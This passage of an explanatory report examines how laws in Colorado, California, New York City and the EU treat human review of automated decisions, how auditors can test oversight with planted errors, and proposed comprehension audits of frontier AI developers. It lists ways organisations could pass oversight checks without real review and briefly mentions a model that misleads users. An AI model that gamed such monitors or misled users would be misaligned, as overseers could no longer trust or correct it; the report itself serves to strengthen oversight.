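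Colorado's test instead depends on the tool's effect on the decision, so having a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a tool. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or public benefits. The output must be more than a minor factor ("non-de minimis") and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying".

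The act replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, and it requires less of companies. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that legislators removed the duty to do impact assessments, and the new act doesn't require audits. Companies must give notice, keep records for three years and explain a decision that goes against someone. That person can ask for "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Colorado therefore uses human review mainly as a remedy after the decision, while California lets the reviewer exempt the system beforehand. The start date could still be delayed, because the AI company xAI has challenged the state's AI law in court, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced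 by Narrower Statute* (2026) points out.

Colorado also has its own exemptions. One covers activities related to technology for fraud prevention, so a Colorado version of DWP's fraud model might be exempt even though the act covers public benefits. Another covers tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. That exemption makes sense for software that puts applications in alphabetical order. It makes less sense for a language model that summarises a CV as "strong communicator, limited management experience", because the applicant might reasonably call that an evaluation even if the company calls it a summary.

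### One tool, two employers

Suppose two employers buy the same new tool, which ranks 500 applicants by how well their CVs suggest they would do the job. The first automatically rejects everyone outside the top 20. The second has a recruiter who spends a few seconds on each name and clicks "reject" for the same 480 people. The recruiter may change any result but never opens a CV. The table shows which laws would cover each employer if it were hiring where the law applies and, in California, were large enough to fall under the state's privacy law.

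| Law | Automatic rejection | Recruiter who clicks through | What follows if the law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Probably covered, since the review is a formality | The employer needs a legal exception and usually has to let a person reconsider |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered | Covered, because the tool profiles people | Duties on risk, records and human oversight; the provider normally assesses its own system |
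| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered | Covered if the ranking outweighs everything else, which the employer judges first | Annual independent bias audit, published summary and notice to candidates |
| California, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered, because the recruiter analyses nothing | Notice, access to information and, in some cases, an opt-out or appeal |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered, because the ranking affects the outcome | Notice, explanation, records and possible human review |

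As the rules are written, then, having a recruiter does little to exempt the second employer. Its best chance of avoiding them is to claim instead that the recruiter weighs each applicant's experience and treats the ranking as one factor among several. That claim could place it outside the GDPR's restriction, the New York law and the California rules. To test it, an outsider would need to know how long the recruiter spent on each application and which documents they opened.

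The cost of real review gives the employer a strong reason to exaggerate how carefully its recruiter checks applications. At ten seconds per application, the recruiter gets through all 500 in less than an hour and a half. Reading each CV for five minutes would take about 42 hours. If both methods qualify for the same exemption, an employer that reviews applications properly pays for an extra week of work and gets no legal advantage.

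Under the EU's AI Act, whether the tool is high-risk depends on what the provider designed it to do, not on how the recruiter uses it. This makes the rule harder to evade, but an employer whose recruiter reads every CV before looking at the ranking is not exempt. In California, the same employer would be exempt, and even the employer that rejects applicants automatically might not have to offer an opt-out or appeal. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the requirement to offer one does not apply to some tools that assess only whether applicants can do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

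### Evidence from New York

New York's Local Law 144 has the longest record of any audit rule that depends on how much an employer relies on its software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' compliance with the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13 (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

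The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have used it but given another criterion at least as much weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer that wrongly decides it doesn't apply therefore looks the same from outside as one that has never bought a ranking tool. This explains the study's title, since an outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer complied.

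The low numbers still count seriously against the law's design. Its main purpose was to let the public see whether hiring tools were biased, but after six months job seekers could see results from very few employers and could not tell why the rest had published nothing. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless" and blaming the discretion it gives employers. SHRM also reports that the law was initially drafted to cover most automated hiring tools, but its scope changed late in the drafting.

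The city agency responsible for enforcement, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, did not make up for this weakness. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the agency had examined the bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the agency.

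Better helpline staff would solve only part of the problem. If an employer decides that the law doesn't cover its tool, it doesn't notify applicants, who then have no reason to complain. The agency can't find these employers by checking published audits either. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. These could help more, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the ranking may see whether anyone opens the CVs.

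### The case for and against the exemption

An exemption lets regulators focus on the uses that could do the most damage. A company that uses software to translate CVs or remove duplicates would gain little from an annual bias audit, and a small employer could struggle to pay for one. If auditors had to examine every such tool, they would have less time for software that rejects 480 people without review. Supporters can also point out that some reviewers prevent errors, as child welfare staff did in Allegheny County.

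In draft rules from October 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed to presume that a tool had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about the person and the outcome was "consistent with" that output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, so the Chamber argues that companies would have less reason to pay for human review.

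The statistical point is correct. Suppose a tool and a recruiter each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of applicants even if the recruiter never sees the ranking. But Colorado's draft lets the company rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. A company whose recruiters read the CVs would mainly have to keep better records. The Chamber's preferred test depends partly on whether the reviewer has the authority and ability to reject the result. Some of Poland's job-centre advisers had these formally but not in practice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups pressed Colorado for stronger rules instead.

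The main argument against the exemption is that it assumes human review works, which an audit ought to test. How often reviewers catch errors varies so much that nobody can tell how well an office's reviewers do without measuring. A law that exempts a tool because a person reviews its output removes the best occasion to measure this, and it most benefits the companies whose reviewers do least.

A reviewer may also come too late to matter. Clyde gives the example of social media, where software flags posts and immediately removes some of them before a human moderator sees any. Even moderators who judged every post they saw perfectly would have no influence over those the software had already removed or never flagged. Similarly, a recruiter who reads only the top of a ranking has no influence over the candidates below.

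How many tools to exempt from audits is partly a question of values. Evidence can show how often reviewers correct a tool and what audits cost. Someone who cares most about rejected applicants might accept hundreds of unnecessary audits to find one discriminatory tool, while a small employer would see that as a poor use of money.

### Drawing the line differently

The simplest alternative is to cover every tool that plays a part in an important decision, whether or not a person reviews its output. The US budget office already partly does this for federal agencies, since a system can be "high-impact" even with human oversight. But any such law needs exceptions for trivial tools, as Colorado's long list of exceptions shows, and companies will then argue about what counts as a summary rather than a review. This is still an improvement, because an inspector can examine a tool's output more easily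 than a recruiter's reasoning.

Legislators could also keep the exemption but require employers to declare when they claim it. A New York employer that used a ranking tool but thought the law didn't apply would file a short public statement explaining why. Researchers who found no audit could then tell whether the employer had no tool or had claimed an exemption, and the city could inspect a random sample of the claims. The EU requires a similar declaration from providers, although it has just removed the public summary of reasons, which would have been the most useful part. Some employers would fail to file, but that would be a clear violation rather than an interpretation of a vague rule.

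Under a stricter definition of human involvement, like California's, a system would stay subject to the audit rules if the recruiter only clicks to approve its recommendations without reviewing them. This works best if the company also has to prove that it meets the definition, for example with records of which documents the reviewer opened. However, a recruiter can open a CV without reading it, so these records are limited evidence of review.

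The most direct solution is for the employer to measure the tool's effect by hiding the ranking for a random sample of applications and comparing the results. If recruiters shortlist 20% of low-ranked applicants when they can't see the ranking but only 4% when they can, the ranking clearly influences them, even if the employer's policy requires independent judgement. If the figures are nearly the same, the employer has good evidence that its recruiters make up their own minds. Small employers don't have enough applicants for this comparison, but the company that sells the tool could run it across many customers.

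Even this test would measure only whether the tool changes decisions, not whether it makes them worse. Recruiters who follow an accurate ranking might choose better candidates than they would have chosen alone, so a tool that fails the test could still be fair. The test is therefore better suited to deciding which systems need an audit than to replacing the audit. An employer that wanted an exemption for a tool with a large effect would have to show that its recruiters notice when the ranking is wrong.

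## How can an auditor test whether human oversight works?

The most direct way to test human oversight is to place known errors among an overseer's cases and count how many the overseer catches. An auditor can also examine the system's documents and design, the overseer's working conditions, and the organisation's decision to use the system. These three checks usually cost less, but an organisation can pass them all while its staff miss most errors. The four checks also rest on different assumptions about the overseer's job.

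| What the auditor examines | Human role it assumes | What it can prove | How an office could pass without real oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and design, such as a named overseer and a stop function | Someone, in or on the loop, who might need to intervene | Intervention is possible and someone is responsible for it | Name an overseer who never looks at the system |
| Working conditions: time, training, authority and independent information | A person in or on the loop who can do the job if given the means | The overseer has a fair chance of catching errors | Allow ten minutes per case on paper, then press staff to take two |
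| Measured performance | Mainly a human in the loop who corrects errors | Overseers caught a known share of the test errors | Plant easy errors, or warn staff about the test |
| The decision to use the system | A human in command, or institutional oversight | Someone weighed the evidence and could have refused | Write the justification after buying the system |

### Documents and design

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests under the EU's AI Act to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might ask whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. An auditor can check these items quickly and consistently across offices. Passing them shows only that oversight is possible, but a failure is informative because even an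 excellent overseer can't halt a system that has no way to stop.

The EDPS's list of common but overly optimistic assumptions about oversight includes the beliefs that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. Someone who audits only documents can easily make both mistakes, because an organisation chart shows the authority and a screenshot shows the override button. Crick argues that an override gives little assurance if staff don't understand it, managers discourage it or there is no time to use it. An auditor could check for these problems by asking a supervisor, without warning, to halt the system, then timing how long staff take to start processing claims by hand.

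### Working conditions

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations in its *Human review* guidance to give reviewers a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior managers. It also asks them to log every override and the reasons for it.

Working conditions can show an auditor that oversight must be failing, but good conditions don't prove that it works. An official who reviews 200 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of two minutes and 15 seconds for each, even without taking a break. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the auditor can tell without an experiment that the official isn't reading most of them properly. But an official with plenty of time and training may still accept whatever the model recommends, as experienced radiologists often did in the mammogram experiment.

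A precise limit on working conditions can also rest on weak evidence. EU rules let airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, which an auditor can check from login records. But according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. An airport that complies might be rotating its screeners too often or not often enough.

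Override logs are hard to interpret by themselves. If officials overrode none of 5,000 recommendations, either the model was very good or nobody was checking. The auditor could reassess a random sample of the cases to find out. The auditor could also compare the time officially allowed for each review with the computer's timestamps, and ask staff in private what happened to the last person who overrode the system. In Poland's job centres, such interviews might have revealed the pressure from managers.

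### The decision to use the system

An auditor can check whether an agency justified its decision in writing and won democratic approval for it, as Green proposes. The agency should have written the justification before buying the system, included tests on staff like those who will do the job, and stated which results would make it withdraw the system. The auditor can also ask whether the organisation has ever rejected a system. A committee that has approved all 40 proposals it received may have seen only good ones, but the auditor should look at how it reached those decisions.

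Dates matter because, as Langer and colleagues warn, an organisation can defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best option available. Without test results, even a good file proves only that people made a considered decision, not that reviewers catch errors. An auditor also has no special authority to say whether a city should use facial recognition at all.

### An independent audit with pass-or-fail rules

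In 2021 Falco and 19 colleagues from government, industry and academia, including staff of NASA and the insurer Swiss Re, proposed independent audits of highly automated systems. The audits would be based on three principles: assessments, audit trails and adherence. Before deployment, developers and operators would assess the risks, including those to groups they might otherwise overlook, and decide how to reduce them. While the system ran, it would keep records that investigators could use to reconstruct a failure. It would also have to adhere to the rules of its location and industry. A care robot, for example, might have to meet both a city's privacy rules and national health regulations.

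Auditors would check all this against "binary (compliant/non-compliant)" rules drawn from existing laws, guidelines and good practice. Pass-or-fail rules leave the auditor less room to be lenient and let outsiders compare companies. The approach follows the example of financial accounting. After the United States introduced common accounting principles in 1973, its securities regulator required public companies to adopt them within 18 months. Falco and colleagues argue that people now generally trust independently audited accounts, except in cases of fraud such as Enron.

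The proposal also explains why companies might cooperate. Insurers could refuse to cover a system without an audit, courts could treat the audit as part of the care they expect from a company, and agencies could fine companies or shut them down. But binary rules are easiest to write for things that leave a clear record. Falco and colleagues imagine a court deciding that a self-driving car needs a "guardian driver" in the front seat. An auditor could easily confirm that someone sat there, but would need other evidence that the person watched the road, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed.

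### Can "meaningful" oversight be a pass-or-fail rule?

An auditor can test some parts of human oversight. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that when an employer's managers and specialists help to design a model that scores job applicants, this alone doesn't count as meaningful involvement in the scores or recommendations, because the design work happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant. This suggests a rule that an auditor could apply consistently: someone with the power to change the outcome must consider the case after the system produces its output and before the decision takes effect.

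Crick proposes three tests for whether a person's involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. He warns that if any of them is missing, a human in the loop can hide the fact that the organisation has in effect handed the decision to the system. Controllability means that the overseer gets the right information, understands how the system fails, and has a way to intervene in time. Authority means that the overseer has real permission and practical power to act on their own judgement. Contestability means that the person affected can find out that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the decision, and take the challenge to someone who can act on it.

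The legal scholar Melanie Fink also emphasises authority. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), her analysis of Article 14 groups its requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. All three concern the overseer, whereas Crick's third test also involves the claimant. A benefits office with well-trained, independent officials could meet Fink's criteria but fail Crick's if claimants never found out that a model had flagged them.

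The table turns Crick's tests into possible pass-or-fail rules for that office.

| Test | Possible rule | What an office could pass without |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Staff halt the system within five minutes in a surprise drill | Anyone noticing when a real fault requires a halt |
| Authority | Officials can pay a flagged claim without a manager's consent | Managers who tolerate such payments |
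| Contestability | Each refusal letter mentions the model and names someone who can reverse the decision | Anyone actually reconsidering a refusal |

An auditor can narrow these gaps with further rules, such as a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. This would turn a measurement into a pass or a fail, but evidence alone can't determine the minimum, so somebody would have to choose it. Missing one error in five may be tolerable when staff sort routine letters and unacceptable when they check drug doses. If a law requires a hearing mainly out of respect for the claimant, no catch rate can show whether the office met that requirement. Fairness raises a similar problem because it has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy them all at once.

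"Meaningful" therefore works badly as a single pass-or-fail rule, but a law can set several such rules once it states what the oversight is for. Langer and colleagues point out that if the law leaves the word undefined, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, while small businesses might avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law requires. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. However, reviewers may be inattentive even when the documents are in order, so auditors should also test some offices whose checklists look perfect.

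### What an ISO certificate shows

Organisations can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes as the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to run its AI. Unlike the common rules that Falco and colleagues want, this standard leaves most of the important choices to the organisation.

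*Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of the international standard, lets an organisation decide which of its activities its AI management system covers, what to measure and how. The organisation must consider a list of reference controls but may leave some out if it gives reasons. The phrase "meaningful human oversight" appears only in the guidance on those controls, which suggests measures such as reviewers with the authority to override the AI. The organisation doesn't have to justify ignoring this guidance.

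The standard requires organisations to monitor whether their controls work, and to consider corrections if they don't. But it defines effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the results it planned. Suppose one benefits office plans to review every flagged claim within two days, and another plans to catch 95% of wrong recommendations. The first could meet its target even if its officials reviewed claims carelessly, while the second would need evidence that its officials find errors. Both could earn the same certificate, so an outsider needs to see the targets as well as the certificate.

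A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the organisations that issue the certificates. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, its topics include choosing an audit team, calculating how long an audit should take and withdrawing a certificate. The standard should make certifiers more consistent, but it doesn't specify how many errors a client's reviewers must catch.

### How many errors to plant

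An auditor can use a seeded-error test to check whether human oversight works in a particular job. Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office checks 200 recommendations a day, and the auditor secretly makes 1% of them wrong, or two a day. The auditor then needs to work out how many planted errors the reviewer must catch in a row to give confidence that they catch most errors.

Let *r* be the catch rate that the auditor wants the reviewer to exceed, and *n* the number of planted errors. If the reviewer's true rate were exactly *r*, and the result for one error didn't affect the next, the chance of catching all *n* would be *r* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *r*^*n*. The auditor chooses *n* so that

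*r*^*n* < 0.05.

A reviewer with a true rate of *r* would then get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, and a worse reviewer even less often. A perfect score therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above *r*.

For a rate of 80%, the auditor needs 14 errors, because 0.8^13 is 0.055, just above the 0.05 cutoff, and 0.8^14 is 0.044. For 95%, the auditor needs 59, because 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. At two errors a day, 59 errors take 30 working days. The same method gives the other rows below, and the third column shows how many errors the auditor needs if the reviewer misses one.

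| Catch rate to exceed | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss | Working days with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 7 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 30 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 150 |

Before the test starts, the auditor must decide how many misses to allow. Otherwise, an office could keep extending a failed test until the results looked good. It could also test many reviewers and report only the best. If 20 reviewers each catch 80% of errors and are each tested on 14, there is a 59% chance that at least one catches all 14 by luck. An audit report should therefore include every reviewer and every run.

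Good reviewers are also likely to fail a test that allows no misses. Someone who catches 97% of errors has only a 17% chance of catching 59 in a row. A miss means the test hasn't shown that the person's catch rate is above 95%, though it may be. Allowing a few misses is fairer but requires a longer test.

The auditor can get an answer for the office as a whole much sooner. Thirty reviewers who each see two planted errors a day will produce 60 results daily. These results describe the average reviewer, so a few excellent reviewers could hide a colleague who approves everything. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers had the same limitation, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

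This kind of test suits people who review many separate cases. A supervisor on the loop who handles one serious alert a month would need almost five years to face 59 of them. Surprise drills and simulators are more practical for testing that supervisor. A catch rate is of little use for judging a human in command, who may make only a few decisions about a system each year.

### Lessons from airport security

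Airports have long used a similar test, called threat image projection, on baggage screeners. It inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

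**Unrealistic errors.** In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Screeners might catch such images because they look odd and still miss a real weapon. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on the projected images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the images also tended to do better in the covert tests. Previous research had found only a modest link in one dataset and none in another, so planted errors may not work as well elsewhere.

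A benefits office could plant errors taken from past cases that claimants won on appeal, because an invented claimant with an implausible address would be much easier to spot. The auditor should also vary the type of error, because a reviewer may notice an outdated income figure but miss a mistaken identity. Testing four types separately at the 95% level would take 236 planted errors, or 118 working days for one reviewer. The method doesn't suit some failures, such as discrimination, because no single planted case has a wrong answer for the reviewer to find.

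The screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them this way, yet their scores still predicted the results of the covert tests. An office can therefore tell its staff that it plants errors, as long as it keeps their timing and content secret. It also has to keep changing the errors. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US airport security agency, explains that when officers start to recognise the agency's methods, testers design harder ones. Managers whose record depends on the result shouldn't choose the errors or know when they will appear.

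Planting errors can also improve the performance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained one. When there were two possible letters to find, the benefit depended on how often the extra screens showed each letter. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees planted income errors may get better at finding income errors but not other kinds.

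This effect is strongest when real errors are rare. If a model gets one case in a thousand wrong, a reviewer with 200 cases a day sees a real error about once a week. Planting two a day makes errors 11 times as common, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate in a normal week. Making half the cases wrong to save time would distort the result far more. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research showing that people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. One solution is to plant errors permanently, as airports do, so that the test becomes part of the safeguard. The measured rate then applies only while the planting continues.

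**False alarms.** A reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches every planted error, so the auditor also has to count how often the reviewer overturns correct ones. An official who did so in 5% of cases would wrongly overturn about ten recommendations a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next, since asking a claimant for another payslip does less harm than stopping a payment. The version of the airport test that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only hits and misses. Systems that insert an image of a complete bag can also measure false alarms, because they can show harmless bags.

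**The test itself can cause harm.** If a reviewer misses a planted error, the office must make sure that nobody loses money or receives the wrong drug as a result. Invented cases that can't trigger a payment or a letter are safest. If the auditor alters a recommendation about a real claimant, the computer has to hold the decision until someone corrects the recommendation. Catching the error can also create a risk, because the reviewer may relax after learning that it was a test. At the airport, the screener had to examine the bag again without the false image, in case it also contained a real weapon.

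**Unfair consequences for staff.** The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. Individual results need to be reliable for this, meaning that differences between scores should mostly reflect differences in ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. That is adequate for a first impression, but experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score affects someone's job. Buser and colleagues use a standard formula for how reliability rises with the length of a test:

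new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the original reliability and *k* is how many times longer the new test is. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a test almost four times as long, or about 390 images. A benefits official who encounters two errors a day would need about nine months of working days to encounter 390. Poor results over two weeks would largely reflect bad luck, so they would be a weak reason for an employer to discipline someone.

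The results of even a careful test go out of date. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, or whether a software update or new staff should trigger one. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automated systems can erode the skills that overseers need, so an office might have to retest people even if the software and staff stay the same.

### Who should set the standard?

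An organisation under audit often sets much of the standard it is tested against. The ICO asks it to document target accuracy rates and acceptable error levels but doesn't say what they should be, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets it choose what to measure. This lets each organisation fit the test to its own work, but it also rewards setting easy targets. The European standard on human oversight, still in draft, could give auditors an external benchmark.

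Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, object to relying on fixed standards at all. They argue that AI changes so quickly that today's standards will soon be inadequate, and that competing sets of rules do harm. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images in less than a year. Other developers built programs that could turn a text generator into an agent, a use that no audit of the original model had tested. The paper therefore proposes a permanent board to develop and keep revising audit methods, citing independent bodies with similar duties in accounting, medicines and nuclear power.

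The case for a board is strong where the errors change. A new model may make fewer arithmetic mistakes but invent more convincing reasons, and a test based on the old mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch its errors. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10% of its test images every year for a similar purpose. Other parts of an audit can stay the same for much longer. For example, an auditor needs 59 planted errors to support a catch rate above 95%, whatever model the office uses.

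Falco and colleagues would give each industry its own national board, with local committees where necessary. They accept that this creates more regulators but expect smaller boards to adapt faster and know their industries better. Manheim and colleagues worry more about inconsistency, which has led to duplicated work and higher costs in the regulation of medicines. A reasonable compromise would be a common method for planting errors and reporting results, with separate minimum catch rates for hospitals, banks and welfare offices.

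A board may be hard to keep independent, because the people who know most about an industry often work in it. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies can capture the bodies that regulate them, and want people harmed by AI systems to help set the standards. Both papers rely mainly on the experience of other industries, so neither shows that a board would make AI overseers more effective.

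A board of experts is well placed to decide how to run a test, but a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, should decide how many wrong refusals a welfare system may let through, because that choice determines who bears the harm. The board could then work out how many errors to plant, and an independent auditor could choose them and keep them secret from the office. Manheim and colleagues would also have auditors examine an organisation's safety culture, as US aviation regulators do when they assess how employees see safety at work. This is especially important in audits of AI developers, because their staff may be the first to notice that a system is unsafe.

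## What should audits of frontier AI developers ask of their staff?

AI now writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies, so an employee can approve a change without understanding it. In October 2026 three researchers proposed that auditors question staff about their own work, with staff answering without AI help, and that companies hold back releases nobody can explain. No company has tried this yet. Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, but those audits, like most others now planned, concern a company's procedures and models more than what its staff know.

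### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The amount of code still matters for oversight, because someone has to either read it or decide to leave it unread.

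*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar figures from Google (75% of new code) and OpenAI (80%). It also reports that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that the AI did most of a task after a general request, while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. A person can supervise, correct and approve work by checking whether the output looks right, without knowing how the code works.

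Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if staff can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer now also checks proposed changes to the company's code. When Anthropic tested it on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it would have caught about a third of the bugs. Engineers had missed all of them, so the tool does add to human review.

Some staff describe losing track of their work. An Anthropic employee wrote of days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. These remarks don't show how common the problem is, but there is some experimental evidence that it is real. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

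### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which examines a "contribution", defined as work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment or a new way of training a model. A contribution might involve hundreds of AI agents and hundreds of code changes. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

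The auditors, ideally outsiders, spend months inside the company and need as much technical expertise as the people they examine. They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and choose which contributions to audit within an agreed budget. They might pick one because it is important, or because a team's output has tripled while its reviewers comment less. They should also pick some at random to track trends across the company.

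The arithmetic is the same as in a seeded-error test. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A clean result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence. Even if 22 random audits all passed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence.

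The auditors first study the code, designs and experimental records without telling the team. They can stop there if the records show that people understood the work, unless they picked the contribution at random. Otherwise they call a meeting at short notice, so the team has little time to cram. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors can add anyone who played a material part. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

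The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles an oral thesis defence. Staff explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display a file but not to analyse it or produce an answer. They must also say if they learned something only after the work was finished, because the auditors want to know what people understood when they approved it. Together, the staff present must be able to explain every important aspect, but no one person has to know everything.

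| Depth required | What it applies to | What staff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process followed | They can explain these thoroughly |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | They know the results well and considered them with care |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

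The third tier answers the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. It also limits what a pass can show, because a team could explain every line of its training code and still not know why the resulting model misleads users.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In the first, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well but wrongly says that the software ignores any test run that stops early. It fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could select a version that never finished testing. Nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every code change and all the usual indicators showed no problems.

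In the second case, an engineer gets an odd test result, repeats the test, reports only the second result and can't justify leaving out the first. The engineer's team passes, with advice to analyse errors more rigorously, because it understands what it did and what remains unexplained. A pass therefore doesn't show that the work is correct.

After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. For a smaller gap, the auditors can give a conditional pass with a deadline. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The company cannot punish individuals for a failure, a rule partly meant to avoid the scapegoating that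 Elish describes.

### Are people reviewing less?

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects, whose records are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026, across 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. The amount of code a regular contributor submitted rose by a median of 183%.

By June 2026, the number of comments from human reviewers per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for changes with no detectable AI involvement, and to 36% for changes with it. The share of changes that a second person formally reviewed stayed close to 80% where there was no sign of AI.

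Comments per line fell partly because changes got longer. For changes without detectable AI, the paper's monthly figures imply that reviewers left an average of about 1.45 comments on each change they reviewed in early 2024, when the average change had about 370 lines. By June 2026, they left about 1.1 comments per change, and the average change had about 600 lines. Comments per change therefore fell by about a quarter, much less than comments per line. Changes with detectable AI also got about 1.1 comments each, though they were even longer.

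Reviewers who skim would leave fewer comments, but so would reviewers who find fewer faults because the author has already had an AI check the code. Someone who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment. The researchers also counted automatically generated files, which few people would read line by line. The data are a good reason to test whether people still understand the code, but don't show whether they do, and projects inside the leading companies may differ from the ones studied.

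The figures for the 42 busiest accounts are more worrying. Each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which the researchers take as a sign of automation. Another person reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. However, the share was still 44% in repositories active throughout, so much of the drop occurred because newer projects were added.

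### Would the audits work?

The direct cost looks modest. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, and about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford three times as much. Finding qualified auditors is harder, because people who could examine a team that trains frontier models can usually get a job on such a team.

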